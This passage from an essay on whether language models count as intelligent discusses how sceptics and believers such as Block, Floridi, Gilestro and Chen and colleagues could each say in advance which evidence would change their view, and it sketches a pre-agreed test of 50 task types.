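The charge also applies only to someone who has changed their own standard. Block had not, since he rejected the Turing test as a definition of intelligence in 1981, decades before any language model passed one. The charge may fit Floridi better. According to Gilestro, Floridi's 2023 paper supported its verdict partly by citing models' brittleness, their failures at simple mathematics and their inability to pass the Turing test. Models have since overcome several of these weaknesses, and the verdict now rests on how they work. If the failures were part of Floridi's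 evidence in 2023, losing that evidence should have made him at least somewhat less confident.

### What would count against a believer

People who say that models are intelligent need to answer the same question. Chen and colleagues have a reply to each familiar criticism. They compare models' confident falsehoods to people's false memories, and they argue that learning from far more examples than a child needs does not make a model less intelligent, since a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. Each reply is reasonable, but someone who can excuse every failure this way is in no better position than a sceptic who can dismiss every success. "Strange intelligence" carries the same risk, because any mistake can be called strange.

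Chen and colleagues' comparison with the calculator commits them to the view that a system that did well in only a few areas wouldn't qualify as intelligent. Gilestro goes further, writing that if researchers had found only memorised material inside the models, this would have vindicated the view that the models only mimic. He also thinks the useful question now is which failures would justify a lower opinion of the models, though he doesn't list any.

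A believer could make such a list by following Gilestro's own conditions. They might draw 50 kinds of task at random from those that most adults can do, write fresh questions for each, and agree beforehand to withdraw the claim if the model did worse than most adults on more than ten. Ten is arbitrary, and another believer might choose five or twenty. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the *Nature* comment, explains that no number is correct because human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so a model may have it in one sense and lack it in another. A believer and a sceptic who chose different numbers could agree on every score and still answer the question in the *Nature* comment's title differently.
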